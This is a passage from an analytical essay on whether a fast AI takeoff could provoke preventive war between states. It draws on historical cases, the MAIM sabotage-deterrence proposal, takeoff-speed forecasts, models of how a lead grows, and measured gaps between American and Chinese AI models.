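Attempts to stop a rival from getting nuclear weapons are closer to the AI case, because the attacker is trying to prevent one particular capability. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps 2010) covers the period from 1941 to 2000. It includes both attacks on the nuclear facilities of states that did not yet have nuclear weapons and cases in which a government seriously considered such an attack. The second group is useful because a list of completed strikes would leave out governments that came close to attacking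 but did not.

Fuhrmann and Kreps find that states are more likely to attack, or to consider attacking, when they believe the other state might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways. The prospect of military retaliation or international condemnation did not have the deterrent effect that others had previously claimed. States were willing to accept serious consequences if they saw a significant threat to their security.

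These findings concern states that were still trying to build a bomb, and an attacker can expect much less damage from such a state than from one that already has an arsenal. This difference may explain the apparent conflict with Lebow's emphasis on an attacker's absolute losses. It also makes the findings weak evidence about whether the United States or China would attack the other's AI programme, since both could retaliate with nuclear weapons. The findings are more useful for understanding motive, because they suggest that what a government thinks its rival would do with a new capability can matter as much as how soon the rival will have it.

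The factors that lead a government to consider a strike may differ from those that lead it to carry one out, and combining attacks with plans in a single outcome makes it impossible to separate them. Wartime strikes are a further problem, because a government that is already fighting no longer has to decide whether to break the peace.

### What the choice of cases leaves out

Power shifts have led to war only some of the time, as Randall Schweller notes in *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992). The historian A. J. P. Taylor claimed that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Even if he was right, we couldn't infer from this how often windows lead to war, because his claim covers only the windows that did.

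Van Evera says he left out the obvious test, whether wars are more frequent in times and places with larger windows, because collecting the data would take a massive effort. Instead he looks for signs of his mechanisms, such as haste and mistrust of agreements, in Japan from 1940 to 1941, Germany from 1933 to 1945, and the United States from 1950 to 1954. He chose cases in which the perceived windows were large or changed sharply, so they can show how windows work but not how often they lead to war. In a 2001 review of Van Evera's book, the political scientist Allan Stam judged that he had succeeded in framing his hypotheses but had been less successful in testing them on a small set of cases.

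The German case is a stronger test because it lets us compare two theories. Hitler's ideology called for expansion in the east, but he also saw windows in the west, and he attacked France and the Low Countries in 1940 before invading the Soviet Union. This supports the view that windows affected the order of his wars, though they don't explain why he wanted an empire.

Leaders' own words are another uncertain source. Van Evera treats talk of a closing window as evidence that leaders acted because of it, but he also says Hitler largely used such talk to persuade sceptical generals to fight in 1939. Levy warns that an aggressor may present an ordinary war of conquest as prevention. Leaders can also hide a preventive motive. In 1914 Bethmann-Hollweg insisted on letting Russia mobilise first so that Britain and the German Social Democrats would see the war as defensive. A dataset that recorded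 only who moved first could miss Germany's preventive motive.

Part of the theory depends on Van Evera's disputed argument that windows are larger when conquest is easy, because small changes in strength then have large consequences. In *Must War Find a Way?*, Betts (1999) criticises the theory behind Van Evera's claim that war is more likely when it seems easy. If that theory is weak, it is harder to say how large a shift in strength must be to create a real window, but the evidence that Japanese leaders felt rushed would still stand.

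Whether declining democracies are less likely to start preventive wars also depends partly on how strong the preventive motive must be before a war counts as preventive. Schweller finds that no democracy had started a preventive war by 1992. Van Evera, however, finds preventive motives in Israel's attack on Egypt in 1956 and in the American war against Iraq in 1991, and his lecture notes add the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

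### Shifts faster than those in the record

The shifts that alarmed Germany and Japan would have taken two or three years. Germany also had a window of several weeks in 1914, but only because it could mobilise faster than Russia, which would soon have caught up. A three-month AI takeoff could be as quick as a mobilisation and also produce a lead that the follower never closes, a combination found in none of the three cases.

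Past cases give some reason to expect worse decisions in a faster shift. Japan's leaders had months and still did not examine their chances of winning. A government with only weeks would probably find it harder to study its options, check its intelligence or explore a deal.

But leaders have also been slow to accept the case for preventive war. Germany's civilian leaders rejected it in three crises over seven years, and American officials debated whether to use their advantage until it had begun to fade. A very fast shift might be over before a hesitant government could agree to act. The bargaining model predicts that faster shifts are more dangerous because it assumes that leaders see the shift coming and can respond at once. The historical record can't confirm that prediction for a shift of a few months, and it doesn't give a reliable rate for estimating the probability of war.

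Restraint during the Cold War is weak evidence that a state would hold back if it expected a rival's AI to overcome its nuclear deterrent. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union while the American advantage was fading, but its leaders expected to keep a working deterrent whatever happened. A state that expected to lose its deterrent would face a much worse future than Eisenhower did.

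## Warning time and the time needed to respond

A government that hesitates could miss a fast shift in power altogether, so its speed matters as well as its willingness to act. Warning time runs from the first sign others can observe until the rival crosses the threshold. Response time is how long a state needs to detect that sign, interpret it, decide and act. A state has a usable window only if its warning time is longer than its response time.

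The numbers in this example are illustrative. The first sign B could observe is that A's AI systems have taken over most of A's AI research. B's intelligence service needs three months to detect this change and three more to interpret it. B's leaders then take two months to decide, and preparing the action takes another two, for a total of ten months. If A crosses the threshold 24 months after the first sign, B has 14 months to spare. If A crosses it after six months, B's analysts have only just finished interpreting the evidence, and B will be ready to act four months too late.

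B could save four months if its leaders agreed beforehand what they would do and kept the means ready. But the response would still take up the whole six-month warning, so B would also have to detect or interpret the sign faster to leave any margin. If B relied on a slower measure, such as export controls that took two years to hold back A's systems, its whole response would take 32 months, which is too long even when A needs 24 months to cross the threshold.

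Warning time can be longer or shorter than the takeoff. Rivals may spot a huge new data centre before a takeoff begins, but a company might hide a change in how it does research until the takeoff is well under way. Warning time ends when A could subdue B, which might be before A reaches superintelligence, or later if A still has to turn its discoveries into weapons.

Faster AI progress gives governments less warning, but their responses don't speed up to match. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, illustrates this by imagining the past century's events compressed into ten years. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that a decision within 24 hours would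 have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

AI might shorten the response time too, for example by sifting intelligence reports. The Forethought paper predicts that AI advisers will help, but argues that human brains and institutional schedules will still limit how fast governments can make good decisions. B's AI advisers would also be weaker than A's. Google DeepMind's safety report on its Gemini 3 Pro model lists progress that challenges the "response time" of human oversight and governance among the possible dangers.

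### When proof comes too late

In the six-month case, B cannot wait for the first clear sign and still act in time, so it has to respond to earlier signs, which are usually weaker. Suppose that 14 months before the threshold, B learns that A is buying far more chips than its public products need. Acting on this would leave B four months to spare. But if only one in five such purchases leads to a fast takeoff and B acted every time, four in five of its attacks would be against programmes that were not about to cross any threshold.

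B's leaders might reasonably refuse to take that gamble. In the earlier bargaining example, B fights only if it puts the probability of a sharp fall in its strength above one in three. If it puts the probability at one in five, it waits, and by the time the clear sign arrives it is too late to act. B could judge the evidence correctly at every stage and still never act. A fast takeoff creates pressure to act early, but a government may still wait.

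A government that would not start a war on a one-in-five chance might still use sabotage or tighten export controls, because these measures risk less. If takeoffs are fast, governments are therefore more likely to respond to weak signs with these measures than with war, unless the rival retaliates.

### Early action, resignation or concession

B's leaders will act early only if they believe that the sign is reliable enough, that their action would delay A for long enough to matter, that they could survive A's response, and that better evidence would come too late. A fast takeoff makes the last belief easy to form, but the others may still be false. Japan's leaders in 1941 were right that their position would weaken if they waited, but they misjudged what a war could achieve.

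B's leaders may instead resign themselves to A's rise, either because they think nothing they can do would work in time or because they expect life under a much stronger A to be bearable. If they expect to lose their independence, they may prefer a bad gamble to resignation, as Levy's discussion of risk suggests. Resignation therefore seems more likely when leaders doubt that A's AI will give it a decisive strategic advantage or that A would use one against them.

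Concession means accepting worse terms now in the hope of avoiding even worse ones later. To concede, B's leaders must believe that they still have something A wants and that A will keep the agreement once it no longer needs to. The commitment problem makes the second belief hard to hold. If the two governments need eight months to negotiate a deal, a six-month warning is too short for concession as well, unless they started talking before the first sign.

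Under a fast takeoff, a government that has no plan and needs ten months to respond would most likely become resigned, because it wouldn't have time for the other two options. A government that had prepared a way to delay A's programme would be more tempted to act early.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues base a strategy on the claim that rivals can respond in time. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear standoff known as mutual assured destruction. A state considering an aggressive bid for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, and this should deter it. Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM already describes the situation between the leading AI powers.

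Their argument starts from the speed of what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research without humans. Even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of AI development into a year, and the resulting lead might last for years or indefinitely. Rivals who foresee this may be tempted "to act before their window closes". If they could catch up within months, they would have much less reason to risk acting.

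The strategy also assumes that rivals will find out early. Hendrycks and colleagues regard espionage against AI companies as fairly easy, and they also want states to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. That could cut the time to detection from months to days. The time needed to interpret the findings is harder to shorten, since a spy inside the company may know what it is building without knowing how close the result is to the threshold, or whether any visible threshold exists.

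Rivals must then disable the project before it "nears completion". If recursion sped up A's progress tenfold, A would make more than eight years of progress at the old rate during B's ten-month response. B would have to act before the recursion began, or be able to respond within weeks. The proposal seems to account for this, because it calls on states to develop their means of sabotage in advance and to make clear which steps would follow which provocations. B would therefore do most of its deciding and preparing in peacetime.

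A could try to protect its project, but Hendrycks and colleagues think this would take too long. They estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, adding several years, and rivals could sabotage it during construction. This is one of the stronger parts of their argument, because a state that expects a takeoff within two years can't wait that long, although a state that began construction years ago might already have an underground data centre.

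If all this holds, a stalemate would postpone superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect the stalemate to last for decades. They want states to use the time to develop inspections that would let AI development continue without provoking an attack.

Deterrence is easier for B than prevention, because B only needs A to believe that the sabotage would come in time. If A's leaders overestimate how fast B can respond, the threat may work even though B could not carry it out in time. But if they expect to cross the threshold in six months and know that B needs ten months, the threat gives them a reason to hurry. MAIM is therefore most reliable in a slow takeoff, when governments also have the most time to negotiate a better arrangement.

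One successful attack may not be enough to stop A. If each attack sets A back three months and B can mount one every four months, A still makes one month of progress in every four. A project that was six months from the threshold would then cross it after two years. To stop A's progress, each attack would have to delay A by at least as long as B needs to mount the next one. Even attacks that did so would not stop A for long if it learned to repair the damage more quickly.

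Hendrycks and colleagues cite the precedent of the early 1960s, when the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. It did not act, and China tested a bomb in 1964. American leaders had years of warning, a single visible target and a rival that could not yet retaliate with nuclear weapons. Ample warning makes preventive action possible, but A's leaders might still doubt that B would go through with it.

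### How long a takeoff might last

Whether a ten-month response is fast enough depends on how long a takeoff would last. Forecasters disagree widely about that, partly because they disagree about when a takeoff starts. In 2023 Davidson estimated a 25% chance that AI would take less than a year to go from being able to do 20% of all cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them. For AI research tasks alone, his estimate was about 10%. He expected AI research to be automated earlier than the rest of the economy, so the takeoff in research would already be well under way by the time AI could do 20% of all tasks.

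| Forecast | Start and end | Under 1 year | Under 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | From 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | 25% | 50% |
| Davidson, 2023 | From 20% to 100% of AI research tasks | 10% | 30% |
| AI Futures Model, 2025 | From full automation of coding to superintelligence | 26% | 43% |
| Lifland's own view, 2025 | From full automation of coding to superintelligence | 30% | 60% |

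Davidson's older figures assumed that training AGI would take enormous computing power. When he assumed a requirement 100,000 times smaller, the chance of AI going from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks in under a year rose from 25% to about 40%. His model therefore implies less warning if AGI turns out to be easier to build than he first thought.

Forethought's 2025 paper on a possible intelligence explosion calculates that once AI does as much research as people do, AI's research effort would keep growing at least 25-fold a year, while total human and AI research effort now grows by less than 5% a year. The paper concludes that this would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. This rate is for technology as a whole, and the paper predicts that fields that depend on slow experiments would speed up less. B can't work out from it how many months would separate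 a first sign from the threshold.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes one fast-takeoff scenario. By early 2026 in the scenario, AI assistants speed up the leading American company's algorithmic progress by 50%. In mid-2026 the leading Chinese company is about six months behind. The American company later goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence in about a year, so B's ten-month response would barely fit. The scenario's dates were not a consensus forecast. Co-author Eli Lifland explains in an AXRP podcast interview, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the lead author's median date had already moved later before publication. The team still saw 2027 as close to the single most likely year.

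The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025), a newer model from the same group, gives a 26% chance of going from automated coding to superintelligence in under a year. Lifland raised this to 30% in his own forecast because the model leaves out the automation of chip production and of the wider economy. If automated coding were the first sign B could see, a government that needed ten months to respond would face roughly a three-in-ten chance of having less than two months to spare or being too late. It would also have a 40% chance of getting more than three years' warning, which would leave at least 26 months to spare.

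Much of this spread comes from whether AI progress speeds itself up. The forecasters track how much AI accelerates AI research and how long each doubling of that effect takes. In their earlier model for *AI 2027*, each doubling took about 30% less time than the one before. In the new model's median case, each would take 20% longer than the last if only AI's skill at choosing research directions and experiments improved. But doublings get faster in 38% of its simulations.

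A small difference in that ratio greatly changes warning time. Suppose the first doubling takes three months and A crosses the threshold after ten doublings. The ten doublings take under ten months at a ratio of 0.7 and about six and a half years at 1.2, though growing supplies of computing power would shorten the slow path in practice. The two paths look alike at first, since the second doubling ends after 5.1 months on the fast path and 6.6 months on the slow one. If B could measure A's progress perfectly, it would know after 5.1 months which path A was on, and on the fast path it would have about 4.6 months left. B needs four months to decide and prepare, so a three-week reporting delay would leave it too little time.

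B is unlikely to get measurements that good. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, worries that the research organisation METR may soon find it too expensive to keep measuring the length of coding tasks AI can complete. He fears that outsiders might then be unable to tell an explosive trend from a steady one. He also trusts his group's model less on takeoff speed than on when automated coding will arrive, and he expects arguments about how to build such models to matter more than new data over the following year.

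The forecasts changed again in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), where Kokotajlo moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. These earlier dates may also imply a shorter warning, because early arrival tends to come with fast takeoff in the December model. Among simulations that reach superhuman coding in 2027, 35% have doublings that speed up at least as sharply as in the *AI 2027* model, compared with 17% of all simulations. Kokotajlo is unsure about this link, since a later takeoff could draw on a larger stock of unused computing power.

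Other work from 2026 points towards slower takeoffs. By midyear the forecasters had added the time needed to retrain AI systems with each new algorithm, which made very fast takeoffs less likely in their model. Epoch AI's *The future of AI* summarises a July report arguing that even millions of automated researchers might not bring an immediate explosion, because there are limits to how much research can happen in parallel. METR (2026) found that changing one uncertain setting in the December model can move the date of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049. This concerns the timeline rather than the takeoff, but it is a good reason not to treat a figure like 26% as precise.

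### The present pace

If an AI takeoff had begun, the leading companies should see their own progress speed up. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up, and its internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). That same month Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said the company's AI development was accelerating and its models had begun to help build their successors, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *布林谈Gemini 4* (2026). The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), published in late November, reports that the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, calls AI-assisted improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities.

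These statements may be compatible. AI could be doing much of the work while research problems get harder, so that the lab needs the help just to keep up its old pace. A faster release schedule is also weak evidence of faster progress, because a company can release several versions of one advance. Google released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) also points out that Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs on its own.

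The first sign of a takeoff would be hard to identify, as Google's coding figures show. The share of code changes with heavy AI involvement rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September, according to The News International. About 88% of code changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions, and the capability index stayed on its old path, but an analyst in B who saw only the rise in AI involvement might conclude that a takeoff had begun. The index is better evidence about speed than the coding figures or executives' remarks because it tracks the results of research rather than who does the work, but a rival government might not have access to it.

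凤凰网 also describes a report by the company Gladstone AI, published in October, in which most of the researchers interviewed expected recursive self-improvement to begin within three to twelve months. Many of them worked at leading AI companies, so they knew the technology well but may also have shared their employers' optimism. If the process began after three months and A crossed the threshold six months later, B would have had nine months from the date of the report, one fewer than it needs. If it began after twelve months, B would have had eight months to spare. To be safe in most of that range, B's leaders would have had to start responding in October, when Google's own index gave them no reason to.

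## What a lead of some months is worth at different speeds

Even if B's leaders know how long they have to respond, they still need to judge how much stronger A would become in the meantime. A six-month lead may be small at the present pace of AI progress, but if progress sped up enough, it could separate the two states by what would normally be decades of work.

The basic conversion is a multiplication:

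lead in calendar months × speed-up in progress = lead in months of ordinary progress

A six-month lead is worth 5 years of progress at ordinary speed if progress runs ten times faster, and 30 years if it runs sixty times faster.

The value of A's lead depends on A's average speed-up over the progress B still has to make, so a takeoff that has only just begun has hardly enlarged the lead. If A spent the first three of those six months at ordinary speed and the last three at ten times that speed, its lead is worth 33 months of ordinary progress, not the five years it would be worth if A had moved at ten times ordinary speed throughout.

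The enlarged lead also disappears once the fast period ends. Suppose A's progress runs sixty times faster for one year and then returns to normal, and B's does the same six months later. A would be at least 20 years of normal progress ahead for about ten months. Six months after A's takeoff ended, B would be half a year behind again. A would have to exploit the large gap within those ten months.

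### Kokotajlo's argument and his correction

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* scenario, disputes some writers' view that no one could dominate in a gradual takeoff because many projects would advance side by side. He starts from the claim that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. The best fleets of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. He adopts the AI researcher Paul Christiano's forecast that AI will be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. A 30-year lead in the industrial era would then correspond to 3 years at the slower end and 0.3 years, or less than four months, at the faster end.

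No state got 30 years ahead of all the others during the Industrial Revolution. Britain tried to keep its technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs took it abroad. Kokotajlo thought AI projects could keep secrets better than whole economies could, and that spying would not speed up as much as research. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme, but still took four years longer to build its own bomb. Kokotajlo put the chance that a single AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage in such a future at 30% or more.

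His figure for a six-month lead is too high. He imagines a leading project whose lead narrows to six months and equates those months with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. At speed-ups of 10 to 100 times, they would equal 5 to 50 years, and they would reach his 30-year benchmark only if progress were at least 60 times faster.

Kokotajlo found a more serious problem himself. In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), he explains that he had confused a lead measured in secret ideas with a lead measured in calendar time. He compares two projects to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. If each project relies only on its own ideas, the distance between the cars grows, but the gap stays at three seconds. If most of the acceleration comes from ideas that both can use, it is as if a strong wind were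 pushing both cars. The distance then grows only slightly, and the gap in seconds shrinks a lot.

Suppose A is six months ahead of B, and then published ideas make everyone's research ten times faster. A's secret ideas still amount to six months of ordinary work, but B can now do that work in 18 days. To be six months ahead at the new speed, A would need secret ideas worth five years of ordinary work.

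A's future advantage over B therefore can't be calculated by multiplying its current lead in months by a faster rate of progress. The lead stays the same number of months only if the speed-up comes from work that B has to repeat for itself. That could happen if A's best AI researchers were themselves AI systems that A's companies never released. It is less likely if the companies sell access to those systems or publish how they work.

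Kokotajlo concluded that his original argument was wrong, and that a decisive strategic advantage becomes less likely the more widely a takeoff is spread among projects. He still thought that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be far enough ahead to gain one. Christiano agreed that a major world power could plausibly pull ahead and win a war easily, though he doubted that a company could. That exception matters here because A and B are states. But Kokotajlo had no data showing that the lead a state needs for dominance shrinks in step with faster progress.

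### The Gulf War as a yardstick

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a technological lead can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and its troops had had plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition defeated them in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology, such as sensors and guided munitions. He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

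The upper part of that range fits his other assumptions. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, making progress a little more than ten times faster. At that speed, a lead of two to three years would be worth at least 20 to 30 years of progress at the normal pace, and a lead of six months only a little over five. Progress would have to be forty times faster for a six-month lead to match even the lower end of the Gulf War gap.

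Aschenbrenner also says that a lead of only months could be decisive in a rapid intelligence explosion, but for a different reason. In those months A might move from roughly human-level systems to far better ones, and he thinks superhuman hacking alone might then disable B's forces. The Gulf War is little help in judging that claim, because the coalition's better equipment was already in the field with trained crews, while a lead in AI models is several steps away from a lead in deployed forces.

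### From a better model to deployed forces

To turn a better model into a stronger army, A has to design better weapons with it, build factories to make them, and then equip and train its forces. James Fearon explains in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that these steps are slow because producing a new weapon system takes a thousand small decisions, making it work inside a military takes thousands more, and the people involved often want different things.

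Sytsma (2026), in the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, estimates that construction alone takes 2.5 to 6.5 years for a chip plant and 1.25 to 5.5 years for a data centre.

To see how such delays affect the conversion, suppose that one generation of weapons ordinarily takes ten years: four for research and design, three for building factories, and three for production, training and deployment. Suppose too that each generation must be in use before work on the next can start. In every row of the table, AI makes research and design sixty times faster.

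| Speed-up in building factories | Speed-up in production and deployment | Time for one generation | Overall speed-up | Worth of a six-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 2 months | 60 | 30 years |
| 10 | 10 | 8 months | 15 | 7.5 years |
| 3 | 2 | 31 months | 3.9 | 1.9 years |
| 1 | 1 | 73 months | 1.6 | 10 months |

If only research speeds up, the 30-year lead shrinks to ten months. Even infinitely fast research would barely help A, because the other steps would still take six years.

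Aschenbrenner expects robots to speed up the later steps too, and suggests that economic growth could reach tens of percent a year. An economy growing at 30% a year expands as much in one year as one growing at 3% does in about nine. If factories and deployment sped up by a similar factor, A would be near the second row of the table. A's advantage would still be big, but a quarter of what we would expect from the research speed-up alone.

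The table understates A's advantage if the steps can overlap. If A could design the next generation of weapons while its factories were still building the last, slow construction would mostly delay its advantage. Both states would field each weapon later, but the gap between them might stay as large. Software is another exception because it needs no new weapons factory, so an advantage in cyber operations could arrive much sooner than one in aircraft or ships. However, Fearon expects that disabling a rival's command systems would have only a temporary effect.

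B might also be faster at the later steps. If A finishes a design six months before B but needs three years to build and deploy it, while B needs two, B will have the weapon in service six months before A. This is a real possibility for China. Aschenbrenner notes that over the past decade China added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress, argues that China's practice of releasing AI models openly also strengthens its industrial position, because cheap, open models spread widely and wide use leads to further improvement.

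### Theft, copying and distillation

B can also shorten the lead itself. If it stole a one-month-old copy of A's best model, a six-month lead would fall to about one month. At ten times ordinary speed, the lead would then be worth ten months of ordinary progress instead of five years. Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that American companies guarded their secrets so badly that China could steal the key algorithms, or even the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). With a stolen automated researcher, China could start its own intelligence explosion.

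Stealing a model doesn't give the thief the computers to run it. If B stole A's model but A had ten times as much computing power, A could run ten times as many copies and would probably start to pull ahead again.

Delays in theft also set B back further when progress is fast. Suppose B needs two months to steal a new model and get it running. At ordinary speed, the copy is two months out of date when B starts using it. At sixty times that speed, it is behind by what would ordinarily be ten years of progress. If Kokotajlo was right that spying speeds up much less than research, theft would do less to close the gap when the gap mattered most. The exception is a model good enough to carry on the research by itself, which B might need to steal only once.

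A company can copy some of a stronger model's abilities without stealing it, by training its own model on the stronger one's answers. This is called distillation. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether distillation and talent can make up for a shortage of computing power. In 2025, for example, the American company Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Chinese companies have nevertheless stayed within months of the American frontier, which suggests that a good part of what American companies learn reaches them somehow.

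### When a head start lasts

The conversion gives the size of A's lead at one moment. Sytsma's report examines whether the gap then closes or keeps growing. Sytsma defines a "decisive economic advantage" as a situation in which an early lead reinforces itself until the follower can no longer restore the balance soon enough to matter.

Sytsma models two economic blocs that differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have to run it. These gaps tend to close as the follower copies and invests. But better AI may help develop still better AI, wider use produces experience that improves the technology, and higher income pays for more hardware.

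In the simplest case the head start is over and hardware is plentiful. Let x be the gap in quality and z the gap in use. Then

rate of change of x = λₓx + βz

rate of change of z = ρx + λ_z z

A negative λ means that a gap tends to close by itself. β measures how much wider use improves the technology, and ρ measures how much better technology widens its use. Both gaps shrink to nothing if

λₓ + λ_z < 0 and λₓλ_z > βρ

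Suppose both values of λ are −0.2, so their product is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, βρ is 0.01 and the follower catches up. If they are both 0.3, βρ is 0.09 and the lead keeps growing, even though each gap would close without the other's effect on it. In an intelligence explosion, λₓ is positive. The second condition then always fails, because Sytsma assumes that λ_z is negative and that β and ρ are not.

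A hardware shortage at first limits how widely the leader can use its AI. But if the leader uses its extra income to buy hardware faster than the follower can, the shortage holds back the follower instead.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with head starts of four different lengths. The ranges in the table cover the versions with fast and slow investment.

| Head start | Follower catches up in the long run | Leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's within 20 years |
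|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20–24% of runs | 39–46% |
| 6 months | 20–22% | 45–53% |
| 12 months | 20–21% | 46–57% |
| 24 months | 20–22% | 58–62% |

Making the head start eight times longer hardly changed how often the follower caught up, but it made the extreme outcome more common. In the remaining runs the gap was growing slowly, and after 20 years the leader's income averaged only about 30% higher.

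About 96% of the extreme outcomes involved an intelligence explosion, and these took about ten years on average to reach the hundredfold gap. Sytsma also tested what the follower could do once the leader's income was five times its own. The strongest package, which restricted the leader's computing power and its ability to expand, prevented the hundredfold gap in 93% of the cases without an explosion but only 12% of those with one. Acting earlier raised the share prevented in cases with an explosion to only about a quarter.

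Sytsma drew λₓ evenly from a range between −0.3 and 0.5, and that choice alone put an intelligence explosion in about five in eight runs. So the shares in the table are not probabilities, and a reader who thinks explosions are unlikely should expect far fewer extreme outcomes. The more robust result is that the strength of the feedback matters more than whether the head start lasts three months or a year. B's leaders would therefore learn more from knowing whether A's lead is growing than from knowing its exact length.

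### Nuclear retaliation

Sytsma says that economic dominance alone does not allow a state to compel others by force. Fearon argues that it might not help much against a nuclear-armed rival. A state with nuclear weapons can destroy an attacker's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy and less than a tenth of the population of the United States, but its weapons make it quite secure against invasion. American superiority in nearly everything else has not stopped North Korea's nuclear programme either.

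Fearon compares past wars between great powers to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually won. War between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which the sides bid by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker state can win if it cares more about the stakes. On this view, the Gulf War is a poor guide to a conflict between the United States and China because Iraq had no nuclear weapons.

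To escape this situation, A would need either a first strike that destroyed nearly all of B's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. Fearon thinks neither is likely. A first strike would depend on thousands of uncertain steps, and A could never rehearse the whole operation. For example, if 1,000 independent steps each had a 99.9% chance of working, the chance that all of them worked would be only 37%. More intelligence might make each step more reliable, but it couldn't replace a full rehearsal. B could also respond to better sensors or defences with decoys, better-hidden forces or other ways to deliver its weapons.

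Aschenbrenner, by contrast, believes that a lead of a couple of years would let A find B's submarines and mobile missiles, and that automated factories could build thousands of interceptors for each of B's missiles. The conversion partly supports him. B also has to design, build and deploy its countermeasures, and if A could do all of that many times faster, B's deterrent might be vulnerable before the countermeasures were ready. Fearon concedes something similar for conventional forces, where he says time lags could matter. But the same slow steps would also delay A's interceptors, and B can start improving its deterrent now.

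A better reply works even if Fearon is right. Two other contributors to the volume, Karl Mueller and Miles Brundage, argue, as Patell and Guest do, that B's leaders might act on a perceived threat even if a disarming strike is technically impossible. Fearon's argument about complexity mainly gives A a reason not to attack, since A would need to be very confident of success, and even a 95% chance might not be enough. B's leaders need much less certainty to be afraid, and a 5% chance of losing their deterrent might alarm them.

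If B's leaders accept Fearon's case, even a 30-year lead in weapons need not make them feel that they must act now or never.

### The measured gap between American and Chinese models

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this scale, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of 7 months from 2023 to about the end of 2025. The gap ranged from 4 to 14 months, and every model at the frontier was American.

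A gap in points can be converted into months using the rate at which the best score rises. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, or about 1.2 points a month. In its data up to mid-August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the highest score, 162.5, and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, scored 157.3. At that rate, the difference of 5.2 points corresponds to about 4.4 months of progress.

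Another way to measure a Chinese model's lag is to find when the frontier first reached its score. Companies release models at intervals, so a frontier model rarely has exactly the same score. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, describes three ways to handle this: use the nearest frontier model above the score, the nearest one below it, or a smooth trend line. The three methods give similar answers when applied to Epoch AI's scores for Kimi K3, which came out on 16 July 2026.

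| Comparison | Date of comparison | Lag of Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest frontier model above (GPT-5.4 Pro, 158.6) | 5 March 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Trend line | About 10 February 2026 | 5.2 months |
| Nearest frontier model below (GPT-5.3 Codex, 156.2) | 5 February 2026 | 5.4 months |

The lag is less certain than the agreement makes it look, because Epoch AI's 90% interval for Kimi K3's score is about five points wide, equivalent to more than four months of progress.

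The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found a larger gap for a different model. In May 2026 it placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. The centre tested cybersecurity, software development, mathematics, natural science and abstract reasoning. Epoch AI's trend line gives a similar gap of about nine months at the model's release in April. Much of the difference between the five-month and eight-month estimates comes from the choice of Chinese model.

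Reports from the autumn of 2026 seem to conflict more sharply. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an October article in a Chinese state newspaper, put the performance gap at around 3%, the lowest on record. Stanford's AI Index had put it at 2.7% in the spring, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). But Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) warned in late November that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, partly because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

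On Epoch AI's index, Kimi K3 scores about 3% below Claude Fable 5, a lag of four to five months. This percentage means little because Epoch AI set the scale by fixing one model at 130 and another at 150. If it had chosen 30 and 50, the same gap would have been about 8%.

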